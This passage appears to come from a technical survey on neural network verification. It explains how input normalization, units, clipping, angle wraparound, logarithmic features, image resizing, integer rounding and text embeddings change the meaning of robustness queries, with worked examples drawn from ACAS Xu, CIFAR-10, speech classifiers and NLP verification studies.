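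Giving each input its own tolerance is better, and verifiers that accept a box can handle this without any change. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes ReluVal, a verifier that lets each input vary within its own interval. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues) does something similar for a related system. It groups neighbouring training points that have the same advisory into boxes, with separate bounds for each input, and measures the share of each box's volume in which the network is robust. This share is the same in original and rescaled units, because rescaling divides the robust volume and the box's total volume by the same product of divisors.

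### Tolerances in per cent

A percentage can refer to an input's range or to its current value, and the two behave differently under rescaling.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) sets its tolerances as percentages of the input ranges. It takes 25 reference encounters for one ACAS Xu network and changes the distance and the angle to the intruder by at most 5 per cent of their ranges, which is 3,038 feet for the distance and 18 degrees for the angle. Rescaling shrinks each range and its tolerance by the same factor, so the tolerance is still 5 per cent of the range in network units.

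MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* sets the perturbation radius as a percentage of the current value. In its example, the intruder is 15,000 feet to the left, the ownship flies at 954.6 feet per second and the intruder at 1,050, and the network advises a weak right turn. The default algorithm proves that this advice stays the same when both speeds vary by up to 3 per cent (28.6 feet per second for the ownship and 31.5 for the intruder). At 8 per cent it fails to find a proof, but either a more precise algorithm or splitting the region in two succeeds.

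This calculation works because these networks take physical units. On the competition's version, where the two speeds are about 0.277 and 0.375, 3 per cent of the normalized values would be only 9.1 and 13.5 feet per second. At an ownship speed of 650 feet per second, the normalized value is zero, so the tolerance would also be zero. Below 650, the normalized value is negative and the bounds are reversed. For example, 450 feet per second gives a lower bound of −0.1764 and an upper bound of −0.1873, so no input satisfies both and the property is vacuous. The percentage has to be applied to the physical value before the bounds are normalized.

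At 25 per cent, the advice does change. MathWorks' search finds a counterexample with the intruder at 801.7 feet per second, where the network advises COC. The page also discusses a second one at 765.4, but this is below the region's lower limit of 787.5. In a workshop version of the exercise, MathWorks points out that such a wide range "covers physically different scenarios", because a much slower intruder may pose no threat and COC can then be the right advice. This is easy to see when the tolerance is in feet per second, but in network units it is 0.22, which looks small.

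### The ACAS Xu robustness table

In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested the local robustness of one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points with five radii. Their table of results gives the radii as bare numbers, and the appendix that lists the units of the inputs doesn't say whether they apply to the radii. The two readings differ enormously:

| Radius | If in network units | If in physical units | Points where the network is robust |
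|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,026 ft, 36°, 110 and 120 ft/s | 0.1 ft, 5.7°, 0.1 ft/s | 3 of 5 |
| 0.075 | 4,520 ft, 27°, 82.5 and 90 ft/s | 0.075 ft, 4.3°, 0.075 ft/s | 3 of 5 |
| 0.05 | 3,013 ft, 18°, 55 and 60 ft/s | 0.05 ft, 2.9°, 0.05 ft/s | 3 of 5 |
| 0.025 | 1,507 ft, 9°, 27.5 and 30 ft/s | 0.025 ft, 1.4°, 0.025 ft/s | 5 of 5 |
| 0.01 | 603 ft, 3.6°, 11 and 12 ft/s | 0.01 ft, 0.6°, 0.01 ft/s | 5 of 5 |

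If the radii are in network units, the table shows that the advice at three points stays the same under large changes to all five inputs at once. If they are in physical units, it shows robustness to small changes in angle but gives almost no evidence about distance or speed, since a tenth of a foot is just over an inch.

The published papers don't make clear which units the radius is in, but network units seem much more likely, partly because CAISAR's normalized bounds suggest that the original team ran its other queries in network units.

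The running times also suggest that the radius is not in physical units. For one of the five points, the proof at radius 0.1 took 14,560 seconds. The proofs of property 3 took about 670 seconds per network on average, for a box 300 feet long and more than 200 feet per second wide in both speeds. If the radius were in physical units, the robustness box would be wider than the property 3 box in the two angles but almost flat in the other three dimensions, and it would be surprising for the proof to take over 20 times as long.

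A follow-up by the same team, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), also contains a hint about the units. It fixes the radius at 0.018 and requires every score to change by less than a tolerance ε, instead of requiring the same advisory. At three of the five points tested, the network meets even the strictest tolerance, 0.01. If all these numbers were on the original scales, the scores, which vary over hundreds of points, would stay within a hundredth of a point while both angles changed by a degree in either direction. It is more believable that the numbers are in network units, in which case the scores stay within 3.7 points while the distance changes by up to 1,085 feet and the angles by up to 6.5 degrees.

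This evidence does not settle which reading is correct, so anyone who wants to compare a new network with the 2017 results should rerun the tests with stated units.

### Images

All the inputs of an image network are pixel values, so the problem of mixing feet with radians doesn't arise. But three scales are common. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. Many programs divide this by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. Many then also subtract a mean μ and divide by a standard deviation σ, separately for the red, green and blue channels:

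z = (p / 255 − μ) / σ

A typical robustness requirement for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, allows every pixel value to change by 8 steps, written as 8/255. The corresponding radius depends on the scale that the network receives. The table uses σ = 0.247, a common value for the red channel:

| Scale of the network's inputs | Correct radius for 8 steps | What a radius of 8/255 covers |
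|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 | 0.03 steps |
| 0 to 1 | 8/255 ≈ 0.0314 | 8 steps |
| After subtracting μ and dividing by σ | 0.0314 / 0.247 ≈ 0.127 | 2 steps |

The last row shows the most likely mistake. Someone who enters a radius of 8/255 for a network with normalized inputs gets a proof for pixel changes of about 2/255, a quarter of the required tolerance. More images will pass than should, so the network will look more robust than it is.

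The first row is more extreme. Stored values are whole numbers, so a region with a radius of 0.03 steps contains no other image that an 8-bit file could hold. The proof would be useless for such files, even though the property isn't vacuous.

The opposite mistake is to give the normalized radius, 0.127, to a network that takes values from 0 to 1 and normalizes them itself. The query then allows changes of about 32 steps. A proof would still hold for the smaller intended radius, but the verifier may well find counterexamples that lie outside that radius and so don't violate the requirement.

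Sometimes readers can infer the scale from the results. Wang and colleagues test a network that recognizes handwritten digits and report that 956 of 1,000 images are robust at a radius of 1, and 721 at a radius of 2. On a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 would allow any image to be changed into any other, so a network that distinguishes digits couldn't be robust on any image. The radii must therefore be in brightness steps.

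### Two sets of constants for CIFAR-10

At least two sets of standard deviations circulate for CIFAR-10:

| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation, first set | Standard deviation, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.4914 | 0.2470 | 0.2023 |
| Green | 0.4822 | 0.2435 | 0.1994 |
| Blue | 0.4465 | 0.2616 | 0.2010 |

The first set describes the spread of all pixel values in the training images. The second appears to be the average of each image's standard deviation, which leaves out differences in brightness between images. Either set works for training, as long as the deployed program and the query use the same one.

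Suppose the network was trained with the first set and the query uses the second. For the red channel, the radius becomes 0.0314 / 0.2023 ≈ 0.155, which corresponds to about 9.8 steps on the network's scale. An error that makes the radius slightly larger would normally be safe.

The wrong constants also move the reference image. A full red value of 255 becomes 2.514 instead of 2.059, and under the correct constants 2.514 corresponds to a brightness of about 284. The region around it starts at about 274, so it excludes the original 255. The query has in effect increased the image's contrast, and a proof may not cover the unchanged photograph. One can catch this by running the photograph through the deployed program's preprocessing and checking that the result lies inside the query's bounds.

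### The limits of the pixel range

A radius can reach beyond the values that a pixel can have. If a red value is 3, subtracting 8 gives −5, which no camera produces. The query should therefore combine the radius with the legal range, and the legal range has to be normalized too. With the first set of constants, the limits 0 and 1 become:

| Channel | Lowest normalized value | Highest normalized value |
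|---|---|---|
| Red | −1.989 | 2.059 |
| Green | −1.980 | 2.126 |
| Blue | −1.707 | 2.116 |

Leaving out these limits makes the region too large, but a proof for it also holds for the correct, smaller region. Leaving them at 0 and 1 is much worse. A red value of 100 normalizes to about −0.402, and a radius of 0.127 gives an interval from −0.529 to −0.275, which contains no number between 0 and 1. One such pixel makes the whole property vacuous, and most photographs have many. A program that instead clips the bounds to between 0 and 1 would set both to 0, which replaces the dark pixel with one of average brightness.

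The bounds on physical inputs can also need capping. In the example with 25 per cent tolerances, MathWorks caps both speeds at 1,200 feet per second, because the intruder's upper bound would otherwise be 1,312.5.

### How tools ask for the radius

Tools differ in whether they accept a radius. MathWorks' verifyNetworkRobustness function takes no radius or normalization constants, so the user has to work out the bounds on the scale the network uses for its inputs. DNNV's example property for local robustness takes the radius as a parameter, epsilon, which is a decimal number without a unit, so the user must know the scale before choosing it.

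Default values in research code often assume a particular input scale. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) searches for the largest radius at which an image keeps its class, starting at 1/255 for the maximum-change distance. This is one brightness step if the inputs run from 0 to 1. Someone who reused the procedure with normalized inputs would start at about a quarter of a step. Doubling the radius during the search could make up for the smaller start, but the final radius would still have to be converted back to the 0-to-1 scale.

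*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes this kind of search as a standard benchmark. The verifier answers a series of queries that share a network and reference input and differ only in radius. Its method speeds up the search by reusing conflicts, combinations of assumptions that the verifier has already ruled out for a larger radius.

Such a search can also respect physical tolerances. Instead of one radius δ, the program varies a multiplier t and gives each input the half-width

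t × tolerance / divisor

With the sensor tolerances above, t = 2 allows errors of 200 feet, 2 degrees and 10 feet per second. Each larger box contains the smaller ones, so binary search works as before, and the result means that the network tolerates errors up to t times those of the sensors.

### Euclidean distance

The Euclidean distance squares the change in each input, adds the squares and takes the root. The inputs within a radius r of a reference point form a ball. If the ball is in physical units and c is its centre, its points satisfy

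Σ (xᵢ − cᵢ)² ≤ r²

Let eᵢ be the centre in network units and dᵢ the divisor of input i. Since xᵢ − cᵢ = dᵢ × (zᵢ − eᵢ), the same points in network units satisfy

Σ dᵢ² × (zᵢ − eᵢ)² ≤ r²

If normalization divides each input i by dᵢ, a ball of radius r in physical units becomes an ellipsoid in network units that extends r / dᵢ from its centre along axis i. Conversely, a ball of radius r in network units becomes an ellipsoid in physical units that extends r × dᵢ along axis i.

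For images, the stretching is nearly uniform. With the first set of CIFAR-10 constants, a ball of radius 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes an ellipsoid that extends 2.02 network units in red, 2.05 in green and 1.91 in blue. A ball of radius 2.06 in network units contains this ellipsoid and is only slightly too large. For ACAS Xu, the longest axis of the ellipsoid is about 9,600 times the shortest, so no ball is a useful substitute.

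Rescaling can change which of two encounters is closer to a reference point. Suppose encounter A differs from the reference only by 100 feet in distance, and encounter B only by π radians in the angle to the intruder, which puts the intruder on the opposite side. In physical units, B is closer because it is 3.14 away and A is 100 away. In network units, A is closer because it is 0.0017 away and B is 0.5 away.

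This affects methods that choose their regions by distance. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) sort about 2.7 million labelled ACAS Xu inputs into clusters by Euclidean distance, then try to prove that the advice is constant within each cluster. They don't mention scaling the inputs first. If the distances were in physical units, the clusters would depend mostly on range and speed and hardly at all on angle. The units also determine which clusters count as the densest, and the team tried to verify only the 40 densest. The solver proved 18 of them completely safe.

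The solver found possible violations in six clusters. The networks' developers then asked for counterexamples with the same intruder heading and the same two speeds as nearby, correctly classified inputs. Gopinath and colleagues fixed these three inputs and varied only the distance and the angle to the intruder, and the violations disappeared in two of the six clusters. The radius then covers only two of the five inputs, but it still combines unlike quantities, distance and angle.

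Their solver couldn't represent a Euclidean ball, so they used the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute changes, with the same radius. They justify this by writing that the Manhattan distance is never larger than the Euclidean distance, but it is actually never smaller. Their conclusion is still right. The Manhattan region lies inside the ball, so any counterexample belongs to the cluster, but a proof covers only part of the cluster.

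Wang and colleagues note that a proof for the maximum-change distance also covers the Euclidean distance at the same radius, because the box of inputs allowed by the first contains the ball allowed by the second. This is true only if both radii are in the same units. To cover a ball of radius r in physical units, a query in network units needs a box that extends r / dᵢ from the center on each input i. A counterexample to that query may lie in a corner of the box, outside the ball.

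### Sensitivity bounds

Some methods prove robustness by limiting how quickly the output can change. A Lipschitz bound L guarantees that the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. For one input and one score, the bound converts as follows:

L in physical units = L in network units × (output divisor / input divisor)

The one-neuron network from the folding example confirms this. When the neuron is active, the output rises by 2.2 × 2 = 4.4 per unit of normalized speed, so the formula gives 4.4 × 373.94992 / 1,100 ≈ 1.496 points per foot per second. Multiplying the two folded weights, 0.002 and 747.89984, gives the same result.

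Suppose that an ACAS Xu network has a bound of 2 for each score, measured with the maximum-change distance in network units. If only one input changes, this limits the change in a score to:

- 0.0124 points per foot of distance;
- 119 points per radian, or about 2.1 per degree, for either angle;
- 0.68 points per foot per second for the ownship's speed;
- 0.62 points per foot per second for the intruder's speed.

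A single number for the maximum-change distance in physical units would have to be the largest value, 119. The bound for a 100-foot change in distance would then be 11,900 points instead of 1.24. That bound would be correct but too loose to be useful, so the calculation should keep the separate divisors.

A robustness proof also depends on the gap between the best and second-best scores. A gap of 20 points is 20 / 373.94992 ≈ 0.0535 in network units. When the inputs change by δ, the best score can rise by 2δ while the second-best falls by 2δ, so the advisory can't change as long as 4δ is less than 0.0535. This gives a radius of about 0.0134, which is 806 feet in distance, 4.8 degrees in angle, 14.7 feet per second in ownship speed, and 16 feet per second in intruder speed.

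If someone leaves the gap in points, the same calculation gives 20 / 4 = 5. Every input's legal range is about 1 wide in network units, so a radius of 5 would seem to prove that the network gives the same advisory in every possible encounter.

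## Preprocessing that is more than rescaling

The ACAS Xu normalization map is unusually convenient because it rescales each input separately, never maps two different values of an input to the same number, and uses constants that stay fixed after training. Many preprocessing steps lack at least one of these properties. For those steps, the query must still cover every vector that the deployed preprocessing can produce from the intended region, but translating two corners of a box may no longer be enough to ensure this.

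### Clipping and property 6

The networks' stated range ends at a distance of 60,760 feet, but property 6 of Katz and colleagues, which requires COC for faraway intruders, allows distances up to 62,000. If the deployed program clips distances above 60,760 feet to 60,760 before normalizing, intruders at 61,500 and 62,000 feet both reach the network as 0.67986. Every distance from 60,760 feet upwards maps to that number, so a requirement that treats 61,500 and 62,000 feet differently cannot be expressed in network units.

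Property 6 makes no such distinction. Its distances translate as follows:

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| What the network receives from a program that clips | −0.12929 | 0.67986 |
| What a query without clipping covers | −0.12929 | 0.70044 |

The query includes every input the program can send to the network, so a proof for the query also applies to the program. MathWorks' proof of property 6, which covers distances up to 62,000 feet, therefore holds whether or not the deployed program clips its inputs.

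A counterexample may not transfer to a program that clips its inputs. For example, a counterexample with a distance of 61,500 feet requires the network to receive 0.69214, but a program that clips distances at 60,760 feet never sends that value. To find out whether the fault can occur in flight, one can change the distance to 60,760 feet, keep the other four inputs and run the network again. If COC still doesn't have the lowest score, the violation is real, and it also occurs at 61,500 feet because the program sends the network the same value for both distances. If COC now has the lowest score, the counterexample was spurious.

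This argument works only because 60,760 feet is inside the region. For a requirement about intruders between 61,000 and 62,000 feet, a query without clipping would cover 0.68384 to 0.70044, but the network would only receive 0.67986, so a proof would not apply to the deployed system. A query can safely omit clipping when clipping moves every point in the intended region to a point in the same region.

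### Angles that wrap around

Headings of −π and π radians are the same direction, but normalization maps them to −0.5 and 0.5, the two ends of the network's input range. A small physical region around this direction therefore splits into two pieces that are far apart in the network's input space.

Property 3 covers only the positive piece, in which the intruder is up to 0.0416 radians (2.4 degrees) off head-on and drifts towards the ownship's left. It omits the mirror-image cases, in which the intruder drifts to the right. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 instead omit the leftward drift, because their headings start at −3.141592 and extend by only 0.005 or 0.01 radians.

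To complete property 3, one can run a second query with a heading from −0.5 to −0.49338 and the other bounds unchanged. The angle to the intruder needs no adjustment because its limits, −0.06 and 0.06, are already symmetric. The second query is necessary even if the original property has been proved, because a trained network need not treat left and right alike.

Two shortcuts fail:

- A single interval that contains both pieces has to run from −0.5 to 0.5. It covers every heading, including intruders that are flying away, for which COC may be the right advice.
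- An interval from 0.49338 to 0.50662 looks like a neat band around head-on. But the deployed program keeps angles between −π and π, so the network never receives a value above 0.5, and the mirror images remain unchecked.

Robustness regions need the same care. If the intruder's heading is 179 degrees and the tolerance is 2 degrees, the region covers 177 to 180 degrees and −180 to −179 degrees. In network units, these intervals are 0.49167 to 0.5 and −0.5 to −0.49722. A program that clipped the upper bound to 0.5 would omit the headings from −180 to −179 degrees.

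Some developers avoid the jump by giving a network the cosine and sine of an angle instead of the angle. All headings within 0.0416 radians of head-on then fit in one box, with a cosine from −1 to −0.99913 and a sine from −0.0416 to 0.0416. The real headings form only an arc inside that box. A corner such as (−1, 0.0416) isn't the cosine and sine of any angle, so a counterexample there would be spurious.

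### A logarithm followed by standardization

Quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude, such as the energy of a sound, often go through a logarithm before rescaling. Consider an input x with the map

z = (log₁₀ x − 3) / 2

A strength of 100 becomes (2 − 3) / 2 = −0.5, and 10,000 becomes (4 − 3) / 2 = 0.5. The logarithm always increases, so a requirement for strengths between 100 and 10,000 still translates into one interval, −0.5 to 0.5. Thresholds on a single input are therefore easy to translate, except at zero, which has no logarithm. Programs usually add a small constant before taking the logarithm, and the query has to include the same constant.

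Tolerances are harder, because no single divisor converts them:

| Strength and tolerance | Change in z downwards | Change in z upwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ± 50 | 0.1505 | 0.0880 |
| 10,000 ± 50 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |

Percentages, which caused trouble under ordinary rescaling, now work well because a radius of 0.1 in network units means dividing or multiplying the strength by 1.585, whatever its starting value.

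Constraints that link inputs can become curved. Suppose that a requirement applies when two strengths add up to at most 1,000. In network units this is

10^(2·z₁) + 10^(2·z₂) ≤ 1

A query format that accepts only linear constraints can't state this exactly. However, two positive numbers that add up to at most 1,000 have a product of at most 250,000, and the logarithm turns a product into a sum. Every pair in the intended region therefore satisfies

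z₁ + z₂ ≤ −0.3010

This constraint, together with z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, encloses the intended region. A proof over the enclosure also holds for the intended region, but the enclosure contains pairs outside that region, such as 1,000 and 250, which add up to 1,250.

### Verifying a speech classifier from the recording onwards

Speech recognition combines several such steps. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, verified classifiers from the raw recording onwards, so that the perturbation radius applies to the sound and not to the numbers extracted from it. They reorganized the preprocessing into four stages:

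1. A matrix multiplication filters the recording and splits it into frequencies.
2. Each result is squared, which gives the energy at that frequency.
3. A second matrix multiplication adds the energies up in bands that imitate human hearing.
4. A logarithm compresses each band's energy.

Their verifier, PROVER, handles the two matrix multiplications exactly. For the square and the logarithm it uses a straight line below the curve and another above it. For a logarithm over the interval from l to u, the lower line joins the curve's two end points, and the upper line touches the curve at the midpoint. With natural logarithms and an interval from 1 to 3, this gives

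0.549·(x − 1) ≤ ln x ≤ 0.5·x − 0.307

At x = 2 the bounds are 0.549 and 0.693, and the true value is 0.693. The paper describes the upper line as parallel to the lower one, but its formula gives the tangent, which is the safe choice. The logarithm also requires that the previous stage's lower bound on an energy not fall below zero, so Ryou and colleagues adjusted the lower line for the square with a threshold of 0.00001.

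They tested the first 100 recordings of spoken digits that their network classified correctly. The radius is in decibels relative to the loudest sample, so at −80 dB each sample may change by up to one ten-thousandth of the loudest sample's amplitude. PROVER's basic version certified 86 per cent of the recordings at −90 dB and 70 per cent at −80 dB. When the team replaced the sloping lines with a plain lower and upper limit for each square and logarithm, the shares fell to 61 and 20 per cent. The network and the recordings were the same, so the whole loss came from the looser description of the preprocessing, which discards the information that several energies rise and fall together.

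These tolerances are very small. In a 16-bit recording at full volume, −90 dB is about one step of the stored values, and −100 dB is about a third of a step. On a harder task with 35 spoken words, the improved version of PROVER certified 75 per cent of recordings at −110 dB and 46 per cent at −100 dB.

Applying the radius after preprocessing is easier. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) varies the extracted features at one or all time steps and finds that robustness falls as the changes grow. These results don't directly show how much noise in the recording the classifier can tolerate, because that depends on how the noise changes the features.

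Another approach treats the preprocessing as a black box. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies random noise before feature extraction and bases the decision on the results for many noisy copies. For volume changes of up to 1, 2, 3 and 4 decibels, the certified accuracy was 92, 89, 83 and 69 per cent. An increase of 4 decibels multiplies every sample by about 1.58, which is a far larger change than PROVER's perturbations, but the guarantee only covers changes that multiply all samples by the same factor. The guarantee is also statistical, and its simplest form ignores the rounding from storing the louder or quieter recording in 16 bits.

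### Resizing images

Resizing an image to a fixed size is a linear step if it uses bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of up to four old ones. *REaaS* (2023) points out that a linear layer in front of the network can therefore do the resizing. The verifier then works with the original image.

If the query instead starts after resizing, a radius of 8 brightness steps in the original is still at most 8 steps in the result, because an average can't change by more than the most-changed pixel in it. But a box of that radius is usually too large, because it includes images that resizing can't produce. Suppose a program stretches two pixels into three by inserting their average. If both start at 100 and may change by 8, the box around the result contains (92, 108, 92), but two pixels of 92 can only produce (92, 92, 92).

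Shrinking an image can turn many different originals into the same smaller image, so fine detail is lost before it reaches the network. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) trained three networks on the same photographs at different sizes. At 32 × 32 pixels, accuracy was 31.8 per cent instead of 35.1, but attacks succeeded less often at every radius tested. A robustness result should therefore state the image size as well as the radius.

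Resizing stops being linear when the transformation can vary, as when a classifier must tolerate small rotations. As the angle changes, the sampling point for a pixel moves across the original grid, and a different formula applies each time it enters a new square of four pixels. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018) found that an exact encoding needed too many binary variables, so it let every pixel vary independently within a radius large enough to include all the interpolated images. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds each pixel's value more tightly, with several connected line segments above and below its true curve.

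### Rounding to whole numbers

Small devices often run networks on integers. Suppose an ACAS Xu system stores the distance as a whole number from 0 to 255. Each step is then 60,760 / 255 ≈ 238.3 feet, and all distances that round to the same level give the network the same input.

Property 3 covers 1,500 to 1,800 feet. These limits round to levels 6 and 8, so the query must cover levels 6, 7 and 8, which represent distances from about 1,311 to 2,025 feet. The network receives a 6 at both 1,400 and 1,500 feet, so it can't violate the requirement at one and satisfy it at the other. A counterexample at level 6 therefore violates the property as long as the other inputs satisfy the premise, even if it was found at 1,400 feet.

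The result also depends on what the device does with numbers too large to store. An intruder 62,000 feet away corresponds to level 260. If the device saturates, it stores 255, which has the same effect as clipping. If it wraps around, it starts again from zero after 255 and stores 4, so the network responds as if the intruder were 953 feet away. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) makes the general point that "4-bit network" doesn't specify a computation. The number formats, the rescaling, the rounding and the choice between saturation and wrapping all affect the result.

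Integer networks also need different verification methods. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, researchers encode them as operations on individual bits or as optimization problems over integers, whereas mainstream verifiers work with real numbers.

A proof about rounded quantities may also fail to establish that the rounded network is robust. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes PANDA, a system that lets a company prove a network's robustness without revealing its weights. PANDA rounds both the network's computation and the verifier's. In tests, it certified every case that the original verifier did. But the paper states that an accepted proof only shows that the rounded constraints hold. Proving the rounded network robust would also require a proof that these constraints are numerically sound, which the paper doesn't provide.

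One way to close such a gap is to bound the rounding error separately, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* does for floating-point networks. The paper calculates how far the outputs can depart from their exact values at any point within the radius, since checking the error only at the reference input would not be enough. It then requires the winning score to lead by enough to absorb that error as well.

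### Constants that depend on the data

Normalization constants usually come from a data set and vary with it. *Fixed Inter-Neuron Covariability Induces Adversarial Robustness* (2023) computes speech features from a logarithm of the sound's energy, then subtracts −0.96 and divides by 9.2, the mean and standard deviation of the validation set. Alberti and colleagues note that such transformations commonly happen at runtime rather than inside the network, so the meaning of a network's inputs can change without any change to the network file.

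This is a particular risk in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Many such programs normalize each observation with a running mean and standard deviation, which they update as new observations arrive. Consider a robot that must brake whenever an obstacle is at most 10 metres away:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | 0 m | 10 m | Distance that −1.5 stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
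| At verification | 40 m | 20 m | −2 | −1.5 | 10 m |
| After a month in narrow corridors | 30 m | 15 m | −2 | −1.33 | 7.5 m |

A proof for network inputs from −2 to −1.5 still holds after a month because the weights haven't changed, but it now covers only obstacles up to 7.5 metres away, leaving those between 7.5 and 10 metres unchecked. If the robot had moved to open ground instead, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, the same proof would cover obstacles up to 12.5 metres away, which includes the full required range.

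The simplest solution is to freeze the normalization constants before verification and deploy exactly those values. If the constants change later, as they usually do in retraining, every bound in the query needs translating again.

If the constants have to keep changing, the query can cover a range of them. With a mean anywhere from 30 to 50 metres and a standard deviation from 15 to 25, distances from 0 to 10 metres can normalize to any value from −3.33 to −0.8. With the original constants, −0.8 corresponds to 24 metres. A network that correctly ignores obstacles at that distance would fail this query, so the team would have to limit how far the constants can drift.

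Some programs compute the normalization constants from the input itself, for example by dividing a recording by its loudest sample. A quiet recording and a louder copy then become identical inputs to the network, so no query in network units can express a requirement that applies only to loud recordings.

### Text

Yes/no inputs have a simpler version of the problem with text. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes a network that receives 0 for one answer and 1 for the other. Verifiers work more easily with the whole interval from 0 to 1 than with just the two values, but an input of 0.97 has no meaning.

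Language models convert each word or sentence into an embedding, a vector of many numbers. Almost all vectors correspond to no sentence, so a box around one sentence's embedding may contain infinitely many vectors but no other sentence's embedding.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how often this happens. They trained small networks to recognize two kinds of question, those that ask whether the user is talking to a robot and those that seek medical advice. They built a region around the 30-dimensional embedding of each of the 3,400 robot questions and 989 medical questions in the training data. They then automatically generated 144,500 variants of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical questions, for example by deleting words or swapping letters, and counted how many had embeddings inside any of the regions.

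| Regions | Robot: regions proved | Robot: variants inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes with radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes with radius 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around reworded sentences | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes have a high verification rate, but for the medical questions they contain only 10 of the 11,209 variants. Cubes ten times wider contain many more, but their volume is 10³⁰ times larger, and the verifier ERAN can prove almost nothing about them.

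The boxes in the last row work better. The team built each one by rewording a sentence several times and enclosing the resulting embeddings as tightly as possible. Using Marabou, a more precise verifier, raised the share of these boxes proved to 11.69 per cent for the robot questions and 61.57 per cent for the medical ones. Training the networks on difficult points inside such regions raised the shares further, to 45.87 and 83.48 per cent with the best combinations.

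The last row is less favourable than it looks, for two reasons. The count includes variants in regions that the verifier failed to prove, so proofs cover fewer than 47.67 per cent of the robot variants. The variants also come from the same kinds of rewording used to build the boxes, and people may phrase their questions quite differently.

A region can also contain a sentence with the wrong meaning. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a language model rephrased a question asking whether the listener is human as one asking whether the listener enjoys conversation. If both embeddings lie in the same region, a proof that the network gives one answer throughout the region guarantees a mistake on the second sentence.

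Other researchers define the region by word substitutions. *S-GBT* (2026) allows each word to be replaced by one of its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, so every member of the region is a sequence of real words. The region is finite, but a ten-word sentence with eight alternatives for each word has 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions. *CluCERT* (2025) instead certifies the number of words that may change. Its definition allows any replacement, so even a radius of one word includes changes that reverse a sentence's meaning.

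*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) keeps a radius in the embedding space but reports the largest verifiable radius for each sentence, along with words outside it, so readers can see which substitutions the proof covers. A word outside the radius may still be harmless, because the verifier can fail to prove true properties.

### Two general remedies

One remedy is to put the preprocessing inside the function that the verifier checks. The query can then state the requirement in physical units, and nobody has to translate its bounds. Clipping fits easily into most networks, because

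min(x, 60,760) = 60,760 − ReLU(60,760 − x)

Folding the constants of an ordinary rescaling into the first layer adds no operations, but adding separate operations to the file can slow verification substantially. When Alberti and colleagues did this for ACAS Xu, the verifier PyRAT took 11 seconds instead of 8 on property 1, and 38 instead of 19 on property 2. It had proved property 6 in 156 seconds, but with the extra operations it ran for 426 seconds without reaching an answer. The team attributes the slowdown to the many small operations their method inserts, because verifiers work best on large blocks of numbers. Squares, logarithms and rounding add still more work, because the verifier needs sound bounds for each of them.

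The other remedy is to keep the preprocessing outside and enclose its image in a larger region that the verifier can handle. A proof over that region also covers every preprocessed input, but some counterexamples may be spurious. The enclosure needs a mathematical argument. Recording the smallest and largest results from thousands of examples isn't sufficient, since an untested input could produce a result outside that range. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* likewise treats maxima from samples as estimates unless a sound enclosure supports them.

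If the verifier returns a counterexample, one looks for a physical input that produces it. In the example with two signal strengths, inverting the logarithm gives strengths of 1,000 and 250, which add up to more than 1,000. One can then tighten the enclosure and rerun the verifier. Adding the constraint 0.8·z₁ + 0.2·z₂ ≤ −0.1086 removes this pair but no pair that the requirement covers.

This check is much harder with text. Casadio and colleagues point out that the embedding function has no inverse, so one can't convert a counterexample back into a sentence. One can only search for sentences whose embeddings are close to it and run the network on those.

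## Stating properties in physical units and checking the translation

### From the network to the whole program

Closing the embedding gap takes more than a proof about the network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* considers a program s that relies on u ∘ f ∘ e, the network f together with its preprocessing e and the step u that produces an answer. A full proof then consists of three lemmas:

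1. Ξ(f), meaning that the network f has a certain network property Ξ.
2. For every network g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e), where Φ is a property of the solution as a whole.
3. For every solution h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h)), where Ψ is the property that the program should have.

For ACAS Xu property 3, Ξ means that the clear-of-conflict (COC) score is never the lowest within a certain box of inputs in network units. Φ means that the system never advises COC when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Ψ could be that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other.

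A verifier proves only Ξ(f). The step from Ξ to Φ doesn't depend on the network's weights, so one proof of it covers all 45 ACAS Xu networks and remains valid after retraining if the normalization constants stay the same. For property 3, this proof is short. If the query meets the correctness condition n(P) ⊆ B, every encounter in the intended region lies in the box after normalization. COC doesn't have the lowest score there, so u picks another advisory.

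The last inference can fail when COC ties for the lowest score, which Vehicle's version of property 3 allows. COC is the first of the five outputs, and common functions for finding the smallest value return the first one in a tie. A deployed program that uses such a function would then advise COC even though the network satisfies the property. The inference is valid for CAISAR's version, which forbids such a tie.

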